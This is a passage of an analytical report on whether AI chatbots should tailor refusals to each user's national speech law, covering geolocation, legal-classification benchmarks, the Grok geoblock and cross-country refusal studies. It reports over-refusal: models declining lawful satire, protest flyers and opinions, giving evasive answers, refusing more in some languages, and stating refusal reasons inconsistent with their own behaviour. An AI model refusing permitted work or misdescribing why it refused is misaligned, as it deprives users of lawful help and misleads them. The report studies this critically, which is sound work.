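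In July 2026 the FTC proposed a similar guideline for AI. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological aims. It adds that obeying a state law is no excuse, but that truthful statements about the model's aims may prevent the deception. Applied to foreign speech law, this would require a provider to disclose what it refuses to write and why, but not to write it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) still object, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, that the government should not act as the arbiter of truth.

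An American user would have little chance of forcing a provider to answer. In 2014 a US court dismissed a lawsuit by democracy activists who accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of hiding their work from its American results at the Chinese government's direction. The court held that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of results even if Baidu was doing what the government wanted.

### The strictest law among democracies

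A narrower version of the policy would apply the strictest law found among democracies that respect human rights. Keller describes a test that could identify the relevant laws. International free speech lawyers generally don't fight a national rule if a democracy enacted it, courts can review it for rights violations, and it falls within the range that human rights law permits. The policy would then exclude the Thai, Pakistani and Ugandan rules, and users everywhere could again get the verse about the Thai king, the biography and the leaflet.

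Of the five requests, though, this version would change the answer only for the verse. French law would still rule out the slur joke, and German law would still rule out the denial text and the vulgar roast. Losing the joke and the denial text would make little difference, because OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict such text under their own rules. Losing the roast would be more serious, because models would also have to refuse ordinary political abuse. An Austrian politician, Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, went to court over a Facebook post that called her a "corrupt oaf" and a "traitor", words that are lawful in many other democracies. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that EU law did not prevent Austria from ordering their removal worldwide.

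Satire of kings wouldn't be entirely safe either. In 2017 a Spanish court sentenced the rapper Valtònyc to three and a half years in prison for lyrics that, among other things, insulted the Spanish king. Belgian courts refused to extradite him. A provider that applied the law of the stricter democracy would have to follow the Spanish ruling.

Belgium has been stricter than some other countries about speech on immigration. Citron cites a member of the Belgian parliament whose leaflets called on people to "Stand Up against the Islamification of Belgium". Belgian courts convicted him of inciting discrimination, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 2009. Many people find such leaflets repugnant, but they are election material about an issue that divides parties in most democracies. A model that followed the Belgian ruling everywhere might refuse to draft similar leaflets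 for candidates in countries where they are lawful.

Citron accepts that removing hateful and extremist material can prevent harm, and the same is true of refusing to write it. Her main objection to removal is that people need to see hateful views to argue against them. Her example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church after strangers on Twitter challenged her beliefs. The objection applies less to a chatbot's refusals, because a chatbot can decline to write an anti-gay sermon and still argue with a user who holds anti-gay views, though the objection becomes stronger if the chatbot also refuses to explain what the church teaches.

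Democracies mostly don't ask for this policy. EU countries disagree about banning Holocaust denial, and the European Commission says that content illegal in only one member state should generally be removed only there. The Australian court that refused to make X delete the knife attack posts worldwide said that enforcing such an order would clash with the "comity of nations", the respect that countries owe to each other's laws. A provider that applied German insult law in Canada would be extending it further than Germany's parliament has sought to.

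## Whether refusals can be matched to a user's country and its law

To apply German insult law only to users in Germany, a provider needs to know which users are there and which of their requests the law forbids. Companies have estimated users' countries for decades, mostly correctly. Working out what the law forbids is much harder, for lawyers as well as for models, and would probably cause most of a localised chatbot's mistakes.

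To localise refusals, a provider must estimate where the user is, choose the rules for that place, have a model or filter apply them, and tell the user when those rules have changed the answer.

### Estimating the user's location

Every internet connection has a network address, and commercial databases link blocks of addresses to countries. In 2000 a French court wanted Yahoo to keep users in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and asked three experts whether this was possible. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France from their addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality. The databases have improved since then, and they usually give the right country for an ordinary home connection.

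The address shows where a connection joins the public internet, which may not be where the user is. A virtual private network (VPN) deliberately sends traffic through another country, and a company network can do so by accident, for example if an employee in Bangkok connects through the head office in London. Phones abroad often send data back through their home operator. The student from Toronto could therefore land in Bangkok, ask for the verse about the king, and still appear to be in Canada.

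Some speech law is regional, and IP addresses identify a user's region less reliably than their country. Scotland has its own law on stirring up hatred, as do the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria. A provider that can easily tell that a user is in Britain may struggle to tell whether they are in Scotland or England.

Account details can help identify a user's country. A phone number has a country code, and a payment card shows where the issuing bank is, though many free users have no payment details. Companies that sell digital services in the EU already combine such details for tax purposes, and generally need two matching pieces of evidence of the customer's country. But the tax depends on where the customer lives, while speech law more often depends on where people publish or read the words. An Estonian on holiday in Thailand still pays Estonian tax on a chatbot subscription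 but has to obey Thai law on insulting the king.

Evidence of a user's location sometimes conflicts. Someone with a Thai payment card and a Canadian IP address could be a Thai student in Toronto or a person in Bangkok using a VPN. If the user requests a verse that is illegal in Thailand, a provider that relies on the IP address will supply it to the person in Bangkok, while one that relies on the card will refuse the student in Toronto.

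The provider knows even less about people who use its model through another company's product. If a novelist in Munich uses a writing app, the request may reach the provider from the app company's server in Virginia. The provider can require the app company to pass on the user's country or apply local rules, but has to trust the app company to comply. More companies can be involved, since cloud companies resell models to software firms that sell to schools and employers. When someone runs a downloaded model, the provider sees no connection.

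### Grok's geoblock in January 2026

On 14 January 2026, after the scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothing, for users everywhere. It also said it would geoblock the generation of such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the German broadcaster DW. Elon Musk wrote that Grok's principle was to obey the laws of "any given country or state", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

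Reporters soon found gaps. The next morning the Associated Press confirmed that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's own website and app (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*). Taylor Wessing cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear that morning. Guardian reporters got similar results from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, according to the radio station LBC.

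For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after the curbs were announced. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Products from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. In October, Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation.

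X could have got these results even if it knew every user's country, because it seems to have restricted some routes to Grok and left others open. It also had to decide where the images were illegal, which was not obvious. In Britain, for example, sharing intimate deepfakes without consent was already an offence, but a new offence of creating them had not yet taken effect. A block limited to countries where creating the images was illegal might have left Britain out.

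The case is evidence about geoblocking, but it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can apply speech law, because software can recognise a bikini far more easily than it can recognise a sentence that could disturb the public peace.

### Lawyers disagree about the same words

Once a provider has identified the country, it needs to know what that country's law forbids. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, tested how far people with legal training agree about this. Three volunteers (a doctoral student in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law) judged whether each of 100 English-language tweets was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The tweets came from a collection about women and immigrants, and earlier annotators had labelled them all hateful. In the table's last column, 1 is perfect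 agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Law | All three said prosecutable | They disagreed | All three said not prosecutable | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 48 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 33 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 33 | 59 | 0.43 |

One tweet called for mass deportation and included a hashtag about building a wall. Two of the volunteers saw no clear racial motive. The third linked it to US–Mexico border politics and considered it prosecutable.

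Three volunteers are a very small sample, and they worked from English translations of the statutes. Judges who apply their own country's law every day would probably agree more often. But the volunteers spent about three hours reading the laws and seven hours judging the tweets, which is more time than a chatbot's filter gets. The clearest result is that they agreed on prosecution for fewer than one in ten of the 100 tweets under any of the three laws, while a filter that simply detected hatred would have flagged all of them.

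Korre and colleagues also asked two models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, to rate the tweets on a four-step scale from not prosecutable to prosecutable. Without examples to follow, the models were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.8 steps. Adding the text of the law to the prompt reduced the error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. A program that rated every tweet not prosecutable would have been off by about 0.7 steps.

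Those models are long out of date, and so are the ones in the first large test of this kind, *SAFEWORLD* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It has 2,342 questions involving the customs and laws of 50 countries. Depending on the question, a model was supposed to answer normally, point out a breach of a local rule, compare several places or decline. GPT-4-turbo responded in the expected way 28.5% of the time, close to what random guessing would achieve. Giving it the correct local rule raised the figure only to 33.2%, so even for a model this old, not knowing the rule was only a small part of the problem.

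### Getting a model to apply written rules

A provider can train a separate filter or model for each country, but it is easier to put each country's rules into the system instructions or a guardrail classifier's policy. The easier method works only if the model can apply rules supplied in its input.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply written policies, using 1,000 invented conversations, each paired with three policies. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, much as a statute does. The hardest expressed similar rules through fictional concepts that models couldn't have learned in training. The models had to list every rule that a conversation broke, usually about six. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the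 middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

These percentages make filters look worse than they would be in practice, because one mistake in the list counted as failure, whereas a filter can correctly block a request after finding a single violation. Stronger models have also come out since. But the kinds of error are worrying for speech law. GPT-5.5 sometimes confused use with mention, treating claims that the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. Models also tended to apply an exception because of one suggestive phrase, even when the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A filter that made this mistake might allow a request for a Holocaust-denial text because it includes the words "for a history lesson".

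GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers set out the relevant context and asked about one rule at a time. At the middle level, its share of perfect lists rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. This method takes more work, since a policy at that level has almost 30 rules to check.

In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), von Cossel found that breaking the task into parts also helped with a real statute. Rulemapping turns a law into a tree of yes-or-no questions. For incitement to hatred under section 130(1) of the German criminal code, a model decides separately whether a post incites hatred or calls for violence, whether it targets a protected group, and whether it could disturb the public peace. Ordinary software then combines the answers and treats the post as unlawful only if all the elements are present.

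One post in the test data called ethnic Germans subhuman and said they deserved to be wiped out. It calls for violence against a protected group, but von Cossel argues that it isn't punishable under this provision, because hostility to the country's majority doesn't threaten the public peace in the required way. A model that classifies posts by how vile they are will wrongly label this one punishable.

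The test used 1,000 German posts, and the main results cover the 868 on which two lay annotators agreed. When asked directly whether a post was punishable, most models caught nearly all the unlawful posts but also flagged many lawful ones. At best, 37% of the posts a model flagged were unlawful. With Rulemapping, 80% to 86% of the posts flagged by the three best models were unlawful, and these models still caught 82% to 89% of the unlawful posts. Giving the models the same legal definitions in one long prompt did not consistently improve the results, and at best 49% of the posts a model flagged were unlawful.

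A legal expert had labelled a smaller set of 102 posts, 93 as lawful and nine as unlawful. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 22 of the lawful posts with the long prompt and five with Rulemapping. Nine unlawful posts are too few to show how often a filter would miss unlawful posts. GPT-5 mini with Rulemapping missed all nine and still scored 90% for accuracy, because most of the posts were lawful. Von Cossel also belongs to the Rulemapping Group, so an independent test would be more convincing.

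Building the tree took about three hours, and refining it on other cases took four or five more. At eight hours each, trees for ten offences in 100 countries would take 8,000 hours, or four to five years of one person's work. A large provider could easily afford that. Checking the trees against court decisions in 100 legal systems and keeping them up to date would cost far more.

Filters also have to work in many languages. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains about 51,000 training and test items in 13 language settings, based on rules from 17 official documents. Those documents regulate AI rather than speech, and the German, Dutch, Italian and Spanish items all come from the EU AI Act, so the benchmark can't show whether a filter can distinguish German from Italian speech law. It does measure how well filters apply a rule they are given.

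OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of simple requests that broke a rule, but wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests written to resemble them. BabelGuard, which the researchers trained on their own data, caught 99% and wrongly flagged 6%. On more elaborate requests, BabelGuard caught 97% and wrongly flagged 19%. Both filters did much worse at checking a model's answers. Even BabelGuard caught only 49% of the answers that broke a rule, though the researchers had chosen borderline cases. This is a serious weakness for localisation, because a harmless request can still produce an unlawful answer.

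### Training a filter for one place

A filter trained for a single place can do much better there. For *TWGuard* (2026), Chu, Wang and Huang of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom retrained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 local prompts and tested it on 665 others. The share of unsafe prompts it caught rose from 56% to 94%, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly flagged fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.676 to 0.965.

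The original filter had missed local slang and abuse phrased as idle questions, a common style on Taiwanese forums. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data, which probably inflates the new filter's scores, and the labels reflect local usage rather than Taiwanese law. The results are still a good reason not to choose rules by the language of the request. People write Mandarin in Taiwan, Singapore and mainland China, where both usage and law differ, so language is a poor guide to which rules apply, even though the provider always knows it.

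The retraining needed only one graphics processor, and a version trained on about 1,100 prompts did almost as well. Chu and colleagues could retrain the filter because Meta lets people download it. Governments and other local companies can adapt downloaded models to their own countries in the same way.

To train a filter on law rather than local usage, a provider would need many examples of legal decisions. One possible source is posts that social networks have withheld. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used tweets that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia between 2011 and 2020. Small models trained on these decisions predicted them with an F1 score of about 0.93. GPT-4o, without that training, was right 80% of the time for Turkey but only 36% for France.

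A filter trained this way learns what Twitter agreed to hide, which may be more or less than the law forbids. Political posts were the largest category in India and Turkey, by the researchers' automated count. A provider that used this filter there would automate those governments' past censorship, including any demands that a court would have rejected.

### Location errors and legal errors compared

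An invented example can show how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for possibly offensive text from a strict country and 9,000 from a lenient one, and users in both countries ask for the same mix of things. The strict country's law forbids 40% of requests. The lenient country's law forbids 5%, all of which the strict law would also forbid. So 850 requests are unlawful where the user is, and 9,150 are lawful.

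If the provider applies the strict rule everywhere and judges every request correctly, it refuses 4,000 requests, of which 3,150 are lawful. If it applies the lenient rule everywhere, it refuses no lawful requests but answers 350 unlawful ones from the strict country. It avoids both errors if it identifies every user's country correctly and applies that country's rule.

Now suppose the provider misidentifies the country of 3% of its users. It applies the strict rule to 270 requests from the lenient country and refuses about 95 lawful ones. It also applies the lenient rule to 30 requests from the strict country and answers about 10 unlawful ones.

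Finally, suppose the filter catches everything the chosen rule forbids but also wrongly flags 10% of what the rule permits. The provider would then refuse 915 lawful requests, even if it locates every user correctly.

| Policy | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule everywhere, perfect judgement | 3,150 | 0 |
| Lenient rule everywhere, perfect judgement | 0 | 350 |
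| Localisation, 3% location error | About 95 | About 10 |
| Localisation, 10% wrongly flagged | 915 | 0 |
| Localisation, both errors | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Strict rule everywhere, 10% wrongly flagged | 3,750 | 0 |
| Lenient rule everywhere, 10% wrongly flagged | 915 | 315 |

Errors in legal judgement cause nearly ten times as many wrongful refusals as errors in location. The provider would have to get the location of about 29% of users wrong before location errors alone caused 915 wrongful refusals. A real filter's error rate may be higher or lower than 10%. At GPT-4o's error rate on the 93 lawful German posts, there would be about 2,160 wrongful refusals with the long prompt and about 490 with Rulemapping. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary requests, because those posts were unusually hard to judge.

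Localisation still compares well when both errors are included. A model that localises refuses far fewer lawful requests than one that applies the strict rule everywhere. Compared with one that applies the lenient rule everywhere, it refuses about 85 more lawful requests but answers about 305 fewer unlawful ones. The benefit would shrink if filters made more mistakes with the strict country's law, which is likely if that law is vague.

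The example also assumes that location errors are random, but the people most likely to use a VPN are those who want what their own country forbids. If 30% of the strict country's requests for forbidden text came through a VPN in the lenient country, the chatbot would answer about 105 of them rather than 10. However, courts don't necessarily expect a perfect block. In a 2019 case about Google's search results, the EU's highest court accepted measures that at least "seriously discourage" users from getting around a block.

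### Telling the user

Legal errors also undermine the notices meant to make localisation honest. With both errors, the chatbot in the example refuses about 1,840 requests, about 1,000 of them lawful. If each refusal came with a notice that local law forbids the request, more than half of the notices would be false, and users would come to think the law is stricter than it is. A notice that the request "may be unlawful in Thailand" would be more accurate.

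Naming the country in a refusal helps travellers and VPN users notice when the provider has their location wrong. But if users can correct the error simply by choosing another country, someone in Bangkok can choose Canada to avoid refusals based on Thai law. A provider could accept a correction only when other evidence, such as a payment card, supports it, though this wouldn't help free users.

How reliably users get a notice depends on how the provider applies the rule. If a separate filter blocks the answer, software can display a fixed notice every time. If the rule is in the system instructions, the user gets a notice only when the model detects that the rule changed its answer and says so. Otherwise, the user gets an evasive answer. When the model runs inside another company's product, that company decides what appears on the screen and may leave the notice out.

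Users usually can't report that a chatbot wrongly refused a request unless they know the request was lawful, and regulators mainly ask about unlawful content that gets through. In October 2026 Ofcom announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it responds when users report suspected hate and terror content. A comparable report on a localised chatbot would also need to count the lawful requests it refused.

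## What current models do across countries and languages

A chatbot's answer to a request for satire of a king can depend on where the user is, which language the user writes in, and which king the satire is about. If the student asks for the verse about the Thai king while in Toronto, then again in the same words while in Bangkok, any consistent difference between the answers is an effect of location. Changing only the language from English to Thai shows the effect of language, and changing only the king from Thai to British shows the effect of subject.

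A model is localised only if its responses change with the user's location. A model that declines to mock the Thai king for users everywhere acts as if it applied the strictest country's law on that subject to everyone, even if nobody at the company chose that policy. Researchers have found that responses vary greatly with the subject and clearly with the language, but their evidence on location is weak.

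### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

The best evidence on this subject comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The Board is a group of outside experts who make binding decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust but had no role in the study.

In March 2026 the Board sent seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each request concerned a ruler, an office, an institution or a government in one of ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce lèse-majesté or similar laws against criticising people in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or barely enforce them. The Board sent each request five times, in English,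 from an Australian internet address, and received 13,524 answers.

Two of the requests were for critical material, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick similar to the verse about the Thai king. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether to support a government. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing that violence. The Board counted a limerick with nothing negative in it as a refusal, so its refusal figures include some evasive answers.

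| Request | Refused for the five permissive places | Refused for the five restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material justifying or depicting violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap for flyers and limericks is very unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten places, and the plausible range runs from just under 3 to 27. Some models refused about equally often for both groups. The Board's text and one of its tables are inconsistent about individual models, apparently because of swapped labels, so the totals are more reliable than any ranking of companies.

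Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects political speech, yet the models refused requests about Taiwan more often than requests about one of the restrictive countries. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the models may be reacting to how contentious a subject is as well as to whether the law forbids criticism.

The models declined to give opinions equally often for both groups. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Three models, two from DeepSeek and one from Meta, accounted for most of the difference over protests.

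Average refusal rates can hide differences between countries. In 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial requests and found that refusals had fallen since a similar exercise in 2024. They also cite Meta's own figures, according to which Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version. But in the Board's test, Llama 4 wrote every flyer against Donald Trump and King Charles, and refused all five against Xi Jinping and all five against the king of Thailand.

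### Refusals that reach users abroad

Australian law lets people mock the king of Thailand, so refusing an Australian user's request for a limerick about him is over-refusal under the user's own law. A provider that localised correctly would not refuse. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want flyers against the Chinese or Saudi government. A model might be less likely to help them, although both the flyers and the protest are legal there.

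The flyers are weaker evidence for this than the Board suggests. Its request for a flyer began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. Demonstrators in Brisbane would probably have said where they were, but the text didn't mention Australia, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was in Bangkok and might go to prison for handing out the flyer. The request for a limerick is the better test because it didn't indicate where anyone was, but the Board's headline figures combine the results of both requests.

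The refusals probably come from the models' training. The Board tested the models through the programming interfaces that companies use to build products, gave each model only a generic instruction to be helpful and do as the user asked, and switched off the cloud companies' extra content filters. A refusal that comes from training can carry over into every product built on the model. An Australian charity that uses such a product to draft leaflets might never learn why the product refuses requests about Cambodia but accepts similar ones about Chile.

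The same models might refuse even more often for users in Thailand. The Board sent no requests from there, so its study does not show whether any provider also adjusts refusals to the user's location.

### Where the user is

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, varied location by reaching online models through VPNs in 12 countries. They ran downloadable models on their own computers. In total, they collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using 1,118 sensitive statements and questions in 13 languages, and counted both outright refusals and evasive answers.

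Users connecting from Russia appeared to fare worst, with models refusing or evading 33.0% of their prompts, compared with 29.8% on average. But this may only reflect which companies serve Russia. OpenAI's and Google's models were unavailable there, which left one model each from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest overall rate, at 38%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the lowest, at 21%. An average that includes Claude and leaves out GPT-4.1 will tend to be high even if no model treats Russian users differently. In Cuba and Iran, only DeepSeek answered.

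Comparing one model's answers across countries avoids this problem. On German political topics, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded more than 50% of prompts from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. On its own, the difference between India and Brazil is too large to be chance, but it is one of the most striking among dozens of combinations of country and topic, and some of those will look striking by chance. It also doesn't look like localisation, because Indian law has no special concern with German politics. When the researchers told a downloaded model, Qwen 2.5, where the user was, its rate of refusal and evasion didn't change significantly.

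The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. The Board's test and the other tests of newer models described here did not compare locations. Lipphardt and colleagues did their study before OpenAI introduced its localisation policy in February 2026, so they could not measure its effect. They also did not include Thailand among their 12 countries, so their results don't show whether models would stop providing the verse once the student lands in Bangkok.

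### The language of the request

In the same study, language made a bigger difference than location. Averaged over all models and locations, models refused or evaded 33.8% of prompts in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3%, which was 6.7 percentage points above English. Zulu had the highest rate of evasive answers, at 24.9%.

Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that strict regulation in Germany may explain the German refusals. That can't explain the Zulu results, because South Africa is one of the freer countries in the study. They attribute those results to models erring on the side of caution because they were trained on little Zulu text. Awkward machine translation may also have contributed, although native speakers checked it. A South African who writes in Zulu is less likely to get a direct answer than one who writes in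 English, even though the same law applies to both.

In tests about politicians, refusals in each language don't closely match the law where it is spoken either. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from 2024 by asking them to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. The models refused about 3% of the time. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, which might reflect domestic pressure. But Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and the model from the French company Mistral refused most often in Arabic.

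A model can also answer in every language but give a different account in each. In *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese version about half the time, as they would by guessing.

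A further test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its rulers, compared with their answers in English. Countries with a free press generally don't show this tilt, though they should if people simply wrote more kindly about their own country in their own language.

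GPT-3.5 and the other models in the *Nature* article are long out of date, but the researchers repeated their analyses before publication. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that they found the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. Tang (2026) gives an example in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how one defines democracy.

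This kind of difference is harder for users to notice than a refusal. A Thai speaker who receives a flattering history of the monarchy has no reason to suspect that the English answer would be more critical. The answer would also carry no notice about local law, because nobody altered it to comply with one.

### Counting evasive answers

Most of these researchers used programming interfaces, but most people use an app or website, which may have its own instructions and filters. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive English prompts from California to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in October 2025, once through each company's website and once through its programming interface.

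The size of the gap between ChatGPT's website and its programming interface depended on who judged the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an automated judge, rated the website as more restrictive in 78 of the 100 cases and the programming interface in five. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, rated the website as more restrictive in 18 cases and the programming interface in 13. Two of the researchers, judging together, saw hardly any difference. They rated ChatGPT's website as more restrictive in three cases and its programming interface in one, and for Gemini the figures were six and four.

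The earlier study by Lipphardt and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their classifier, trained to spot evasive answers, found them in 54% of replies, while Gemini and a GPT model found them in 16% and 17%. The researchers checked more than 12,000 classifications by hand and agreed with their classifier in 91% of cases. But the classifier counts an answer as evasive if it disagrees with a hateful remark, which many people would call a direct reply.

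Outright refusals are easier to recognise than evasion. In the Board's study, pairs of human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 390 answers, and the automated labels matched the reviewers' verdicts 97% of the time. The Board's gap between 14% and 34% is therefore much more reliable than any published figure for evasion.

### Why models refuse more about some countries

The reasons models give for refusing are poor evidence of why they refuse. When the Board asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a flyer against President Erdoğan, it replied that it couldn't make one about any political figure, "regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about the Thai king, saying it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws". That may be the real cause, but a model generates its explanation in the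 same way as any other text, so the explanation may not describe the process that led to the refusal.

Training data is one likely cause. Waight and colleagues searched a public collection of Chinese web pages that developers use for training, and found that 1.64% of the documents shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These documents outnumbered those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from this material, so they had probably seen it in training.

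The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on additional documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese texts had a weaker effect. Recently added documents influence a model more than old ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of such articles in ordinary training, but it shows that they can shift a model's answers. The problem may be worse in smaller languages. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media account for as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

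A state that fills its own press with approved articles and removes critical ones also changes what AI models learn, even if it isn't targeting them. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government targeted models in the past.

State propaganda is a less convincing explanation for the Board's results, because the Board asked in English. Models that had absorbed the Chinese government's view of itself should also have praised it, but whenever Llama 4 gave an opinion on supporting one of the restrictive governments, its answer was no, nearly always citing human rights. English-language news in the training data offers a better explanation. It contains many reports of people jailed for criticising the Thai king, and a model could learn from them to associate such criticism with danger.

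That association would matter more in a model also trained to avoid harm. The Board found signs of such caution. Of 232 answers advising against protests in the restrictive countries, 133 came with reasoning that mentioned "risk", compared with 18 of 145 such answers for the permissive countries. Models also refused flyers more often than limericks. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post. In both cases, models were more reluctant to write something that a user might act on or publish.

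Concern for the user is a better reason for a model to hesitate over writing a flyer for a protest in Bangkok than over writing a limerick for someone who may be in Australia.

Companies may also have written rules or built filters that protect certain governments. The best evidence concerns Chinese and Russian models. Lipphardt and colleagues compared DeepSeek's online service with a copy of the same model running on their own computers. The online service refused or evaded 41% of prompts about religion in China, compared with about 24% for the copy, which suggests the company had added something to the service. Noels and colleagues found that GigaChat and YandexGPT returned identical refusals to different questions, a sign of prewritten text from a filter. Both models refused most often about people born in Russia.

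Filters don't always match the law of the provider's country. With its default safety filters on, Gemini refused most often when asked about politicians from the United States and other developed countries, where criticizing them is mostly legal. Google presumably had other reasons, such as avoiding accusations of political bias.

There is much less sign of a deliberate rule behind American models' refusals to criticise foreign rulers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules don't forbid satire of kings unless the user's own law does. A deliberate policy would also probably produce more even refusals. The models refused to give opinions on 41% of requests for both groups of countries, and the Board thinks companies' design choices account for much of this. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The models' uneven refusals to write flyers and limericks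 look more like an accident of training, made worse by caution.

Outsiders can't rule out a private instruction or an informal request from a government. The Associated Press asked several AI companies about the Board's findings and received no immediate replies, according to Tang. The companies could settle much of the question by saying whether any government has asked for such refusals and by testing whether their models treat similar requests about different countries alike.

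### What these tests show about slurs

These studies provide a good deal of evidence about satire of rulers and very little about slurs. The Board's limericks closely match one of the five requests, the verse about the king, and are a milder version of another, the roast of a minister. Neither the Board nor Waight and colleagues asked a model to translate a passage containing a slur, write a joke with one, or deny the Holocaust.

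The two studies by Lipphardt and colleagues come closest. The larger one includes 114 statements the researchers classed as hate speech. In one, the speaker uses a slur for Chinese people and expresses a wish not to associate with them. Models refused 8.5% of these prompts outright and answered 53% in ways the researchers counted as evasive.

The second figure is a poor measure of censorship, because it includes replies that only disagree with a hateful remark. One remark called gay people a burden on society, and Gemini replied that it strongly disagreed and explained why. Gemini didn't withhold anything the user had asked for, and a model that disagrees with a hateful remark may still be willing to translate it for a novelist.

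The results by location are also of little use for slurs. Models refused or evaded hate speech prompts 54.5% more often than average when the connection came from China, but only DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini answered there, so the mix of models may account for the difference. The comparison of websites and programming interfaces included just 20 hate speech prompts, and Gemini showed no overall gap between the two on those prompts when GPT-4o judged the responses.

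A direct test would repeatedly send current chatbots the translation and the joke, with the same slur in both, from several countries and in several languages. Speakers of each language would have to grade the answers, because automated judges agree poorly about evasion. The translation matters most because it is lawful in all six countries compared earlier. If a chatbot translated the passage from English into German but refused to translate it into Zulu, speech law could not explain the difference.

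## Which national speech laws a provider should follow, and how far they reach

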